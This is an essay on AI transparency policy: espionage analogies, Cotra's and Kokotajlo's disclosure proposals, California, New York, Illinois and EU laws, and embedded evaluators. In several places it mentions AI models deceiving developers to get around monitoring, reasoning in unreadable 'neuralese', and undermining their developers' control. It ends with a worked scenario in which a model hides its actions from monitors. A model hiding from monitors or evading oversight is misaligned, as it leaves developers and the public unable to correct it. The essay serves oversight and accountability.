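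These benefits and harms came mostly from different kinds of spying. The spies in the Manhattan Project copied designs, which shortened the American lead. The satellites counted launchers, which corrected a false fear without teaching the United States how to build a missile. But even accurate intelligence can add to the hurry. In 1968, the CIA reported that the Soviet Union might soon send people around the Moon. This was one reason NASA sent Apollo 8 there that December, on only the third flight of its giant rocket. A delay in building the lunar lander was probably the more important reason.

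Trying to stop spies can also help rivals. The United States deported Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket engineer, over unproven allegations of spying, and he went on to build missiles for China. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* warns that a careful AI project that rejects researchers on security grounds may lose them to less careful rivals.

How much a spy could shorten an AI lead depends on where the lead comes from. A simple idea is easy to steal, but a lead based on computing power is harder to steal, and so is an experienced researcher's sense of which experiments are worth trying. Someone who copies a model's weights, however, gets the finished product of all the computing power used to train it. The atomic race had no close parallel to this. A Soviet spy who copied the design of the plutonium bomb still left his country with years of work to produce the plutonium.

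## Can the public be informed without making the race closer?

A disclosure rule could make AI companies reveal what their systems can do and what has gone wrong, but not how to build them, much as satellites counted Soviet missile launchers without showing how to make one. If the rule covered every developer, a company with a large lead would have to report like any other, so the public would not need a close race to stay informed. Existing proposals and laws differ in what companies must reveal, to whom and how soon, whether anyone can check it, and how much it helps rivals.

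### Reports every three months

Companies usually publish a model's benchmark scores when they release it. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that she would rather they published their best internal scores on a fixed schedule, such as every three months. The scores would cover hacking, software engineering and the ability to work without supervision. She would accept scores published only at release if the company also guaranteed that its internal systems were not far ahead of its public ones.

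Cotra would also like to know how much of its own research a company hands over to AI. Executives sometimes boast about the share of code that AI writes, but she is more interested in the share of code changes that AI mostly writes and mostly reviews. Suppose AI writes 90% of the changes to a company's code. If people review them all, the work can go only as fast as they can read. If AI also reviews 80% of those changes, then 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of all changes are added with little human attention. A rise in this figure would suggest that the systems had become more capable and that the company was trusting them with more decisions.

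Cotra's list also includes the most worrying incidents. Because these are embarrassing, she suggests that companies could report them to a third party, which would publish totals for the whole industry. But there are so few companies that readers could often guess which one was responsible.

She wants the public, not only a government office, to see all this, partly because nobody yet knows which signs of danger matter most. Scientists would need to argue about the data and change their questions as they learned more. She also thinks society will respond to an alarm only if people know everyone else has heard it too. She compares this to Joe Biden's poor debate performance in 2024, which led to weeks of public argument and ended his candidacy. She doubts a small group of officials could have achieved the same result.

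Companies already publish benchmark scores at release, so disclosing them earlier would give rivals little help, although rivals would learn sooner that something had worked. Figures on the share of research done by AI are more sensitive. Cotra would start with whatever reveals most about a possible intelligence explosion with the fewest drawbacks, and does not think campaigners should insist on her whole list.

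Her proposal has two weaknesses. A company could keep its reported scores low by testing its best system badly or not at all, so somebody else would have to check. And a model finished the day after one report would stay undisclosed for three months, and could help build its successor in that time.

### Ten thousand outside researchers

Kokotajlo's essay for the AI Futures Project proposes commitments that would take effect once a company's internal system reached certain benchmark scores. The company would then publish its best internal results on every important capability. It would give at least 10,000 outside researchers heavily monitored access to all the models it was still using internally, so that they could look for faults and study alignment. It would also publish and keep updating a safety case, a document explaining why it believed it was not endangering the public. Employees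 could criticise the safety case in public without asking permission.

This would be much easier to check than a table of scores, because outsiders could run their own tests. Rivals would also learn more from it. Some of the 10,000 would probably talk to competitors, and a competitor could train its own model on the answers they collected. Proof that an approach works might also help rivals raise money to copy it.

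Kokotajlo replies that company leaders and officials will exaggerate how much disclosure would help rivals. He expects the main foreign adversaries, such as the Chinese government, to learn most of the information anyway through spying and hacking. He adds that the arguments in a safety case would not help anyone build AI faster.

His reply is stronger for China than for other American companies, which presumably do not spy on each other as well as a state can. Disclosure could therefore shorten a company's lead over its American rivals. This would reduce safety if the company would have spent the extra months on testing. But if it would have spent them getting further ahead, a shorter lead would reduce safety little, and the public would gain thousands of people looking for faults.

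### Publishing nearly all the research

By 2026, Kokotajlo wanted to go much further. On a Lawfare podcast that August, he described *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow down and to do all new AI research in transparent data centres. Inspectors from both countries, and perhaps from others such as Singapore and Switzerland, would make sure the centres logged and published their work. Separate data centres would serve customers, whose conversations would stay private. In the scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

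The plan calls this arrangement "total research transparency". Outsiders could read the training code, see experimental results, and pay to run their own experiments on unfinished models. The model weights, a significant part of the training data and a small amount of other sensitive information would stay secret. To prevent theft, the plan limits the data leaving a research centre to about one megabyte per second and lets anyone inspect it. A model with a trillion weights of two bytes each takes up two million megabytes, so smuggling it out would take at least 23 days.

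Kokotajlo does not want to rely on a regulator alone, because its few staff might lack expertise or come under the companies' influence. If the records were public, outsiders could also see whether the regulator was treating some companies unfairly.

A METR staff member supports total transparency on the blog Planned Obsolescence, after working with more limited disclosure. For a report on the risk of losing control of AI, METR sent questions to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. It had to show in advance how each piece of information it wanted to publish related to that risk. It could ask whether a model reasoned in "neuralese", an internal code that people cannot read (all four companies said no), but it could not ask the companies to describe their training in detail. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and the companies could remove whatever they liked before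 publication. For months, only a few people at METR could discuss everything the companies had told them. When more people joined, they raised many points that the first group had missed.

The same writer admits that total transparency would destroy most of the value of the companies' secrets and give up much of the American lead over China. The designers of *AI 2040* have made a very rough guess at how much of the progress in algorithms would leak to secret projects under three arrangements. Suppose a developer is nine months ahead, six of those months come from better algorithms, and a rival can use whatever leaks at once:

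| Arrangement | Share of algorithms that leaks | Lead that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | 67% | 5.0 months |
| Researchers work at a secure site but can come and go, and the public sees only edited reports of their work | 47% | 6.2 months |
| Researchers and inspectors cannot leave the site or send messages out | 14% | 8.2 months |

Kokotajlo wants companies in several countries to catch up with the leader so that no company or government can monopolise AI. The plan's designers also argue that companies would have less reason to hurry if they could not keep better algorithms secret. But they acknowledge that companies might avoid studying their models' faults if they could not hide embarrassing results. Total transparency informs the public and also makes the race closer, and it relies on the agreement with China to keep the race slow.

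### What the laws require

Existing laws require much less. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and most of its requirements apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a general account of how they manage catastrophic risk, including risk from internal use. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The companies must also publish a summary of their risk assessments for a new model, but only when they release it to outsiders.

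The company must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule of its choosing. Only officials with a specific need to know may read these summaries, and the public cannot obtain them through a records request. According to an analysis for the California Legislature (2025), amendments removed these assessments from the bill's public disclosures. A committee of the California State Assembly had also added yearly outside audits starting in 2030, but the final law does not require them.

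Companies must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it, and must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. These reports are confidential too. From January 2027, the state will publish an annual summary that does not name companies.

The definition of an incident is narrow. Loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face might therefore not count. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and the state's attorney general said the break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. If he is right,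 the incidents that made the news were probably a small part of the total.

SB 53 also forbids companies to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which makes their voluntary claims a little more believable. The law protects safety staff who take serious concerns to the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager. It does not protect staff who go to a journalist in the same way, although that is how the public learned about Agent-4 in *AI 2027* and about the real unreleased models in November 2026.

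New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and resembles California's law, but gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident. It also creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee the companies. Illinois' SB 315 covers outside audits, which California's law left out. These audits can show whether a company follows its own safety rules. But the public learns only what the auditor publishes, and an auditor who checks compliance may have no reason to report how capable a hidden model is.

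The European Union's rules for general-purpose models require companies to assess and reduce the risks of their most powerful models and to report serious incidents. A company must also notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass a threshold of 10²⁵ calculations. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) notes that these disclosures go directly to regulators, whereas California requires public reports. The European rules mainly cover models that a company puts on the market, so they may not apply to a model it keeps for its own research.

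### Evaluators inside the companies

A company can also let a few outsiders see its secrets and publish their conclusions. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is the only way to make outside testing meaningful. The attack on Hugging Face happened long before development finished, so tests of a finished model could not have prevented it. The danger also depends on how well a company monitors its models and responds to warnings, which outsiders cannot learn just by testing the model.

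An embedded evaluator works inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Amodei promised to admit such evaluators in September 2026, and Altman said that OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) supports using them instead of publishing everything because some of the evidence could help criminals and some, such as details of training and computing power, is commercially sensitive. If the arrangement works, the public gets an independent judgement without rivals learning much.

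By the end of November, the two companies had made these arrangements:

| Company | Evaluator | The evaluator's work |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Assesses risks with employee-like access, and will publish the results |
| Anthropic | Accenture, a consulting firm | Follows how Anthropic trains and deploys its models |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Six people spend four months examining whether models try to undermine the company's control over them or their successors |
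| OpenAI | METR | Makes two assessments, of alignment and monitoring, during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
| OpenAI | Transluce | Spends six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | Analyses models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and will publish what it finds |

Anthropic is also working with SecureBio. These arrangements were too new to have produced much. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* appeared on 16 November, three days after Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and both describe work not yet done.

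Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may not achieve much if evaluators have too little access or too few resources, or if companies ignore their findings. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, Apollo can examine only agreed claims, models and periods at OpenAI, and can speak only to employees whom OpenAI has authorised. OpenAI can withhold information to protect security or trade secrets, but has promised not to withhold it just because it looks bad. It can also restrict the evidence that Apollo publishes to support its conclusions. But Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses that Apollo is allowed to tell the public about these limits, so readers will know what it could not check.

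Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but argued that the pilots fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. OpenAI had already dismissed three employees in the autumn, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), and two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said they had broken its rules on sensitive information.

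Money can also compromise an evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its evaluation and already runs a joint business group with the firm. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that nobody who has other significant business with an AI company should do this work. METR now works inside both leading companies, and an evaluator in that position could carry ideas between them. OpenAI's protocol includes rules on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, which may reduce that risk.

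### One hidden model under each rule

Suppose a Californian company with a nine-month lead finishes training a model on 1 February 2027 and starts using it for research the same day. The model is large enough for all these laws. On 10 April, staff discover that it has been hiding some of its actions from the company's monitors during ordinary work, in a way that materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. The company puts the model on sale on 1 November. If it obeys each rule, this is roughly what would happen:

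| Rule | What comes to light, and when | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The state receives an incident report by 25 April and a summary of any internal risk assessment by about 1 May. The public sees a risk summary on 1 November and perhaps an anonymous mention of the incident in January 2028. | From the public, the model itself until November. The law never requires the company to reveal how much the model sped up its research. |
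| New York's RAISE Act | The state receives an incident report by 13 April. | Much the same as in California |
| Illinois' SB 315 | An auditor may find that the company broke its own safety rules. | Anything the auditor does not examine or publish |
| EU rules | If the company plans to sell the model in Europe, the Commission probably hears of it before training ends. | From the public, almost everything until the sale |
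| Embedded evaluators | If their agreement covers the model, they can study it from the start. After a four-month assessment, they might publish in June. | Evidence that the company withholds, and models outside the agreement |
| Cotra's reports | The public sees the model's scores and AI's share of research on 31 March, and learns of the incident on 30 June. | How the company built the model |
| Kokotajlo's commitments | If the model reaches the agreed scores, outside researchers can use it from February, and might discover the deception before the staff do. | The weights and most training methods |
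| Total research transparency | Anyone can follow the training before February. | The weights, a significant part of the training data and a little other information |

Under the three American laws, the public might know nothing about this model for nine months, as long as the company's whole lead. Cotra's reports would cut that to two months without revealing how to build the model. If embedded evaluators also confirmed the scores, the company could not easily understate them. Rivals would still learn that such a model was possible, which might lead them to work harder or help them attract more investment. But they would have much less to copy than under total transparency.

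All this depends on the company obeying the law. California can fine it at most $1 million per violation. If nine months of secrecy were worth $1 billion to the company, it could pay the maximum fine for 100 violations and still come out $900 million ahead. The EU can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, or $1.5 billion for a company with $50 billion in turnover, but EU rules may not cover a model that the company never sells.
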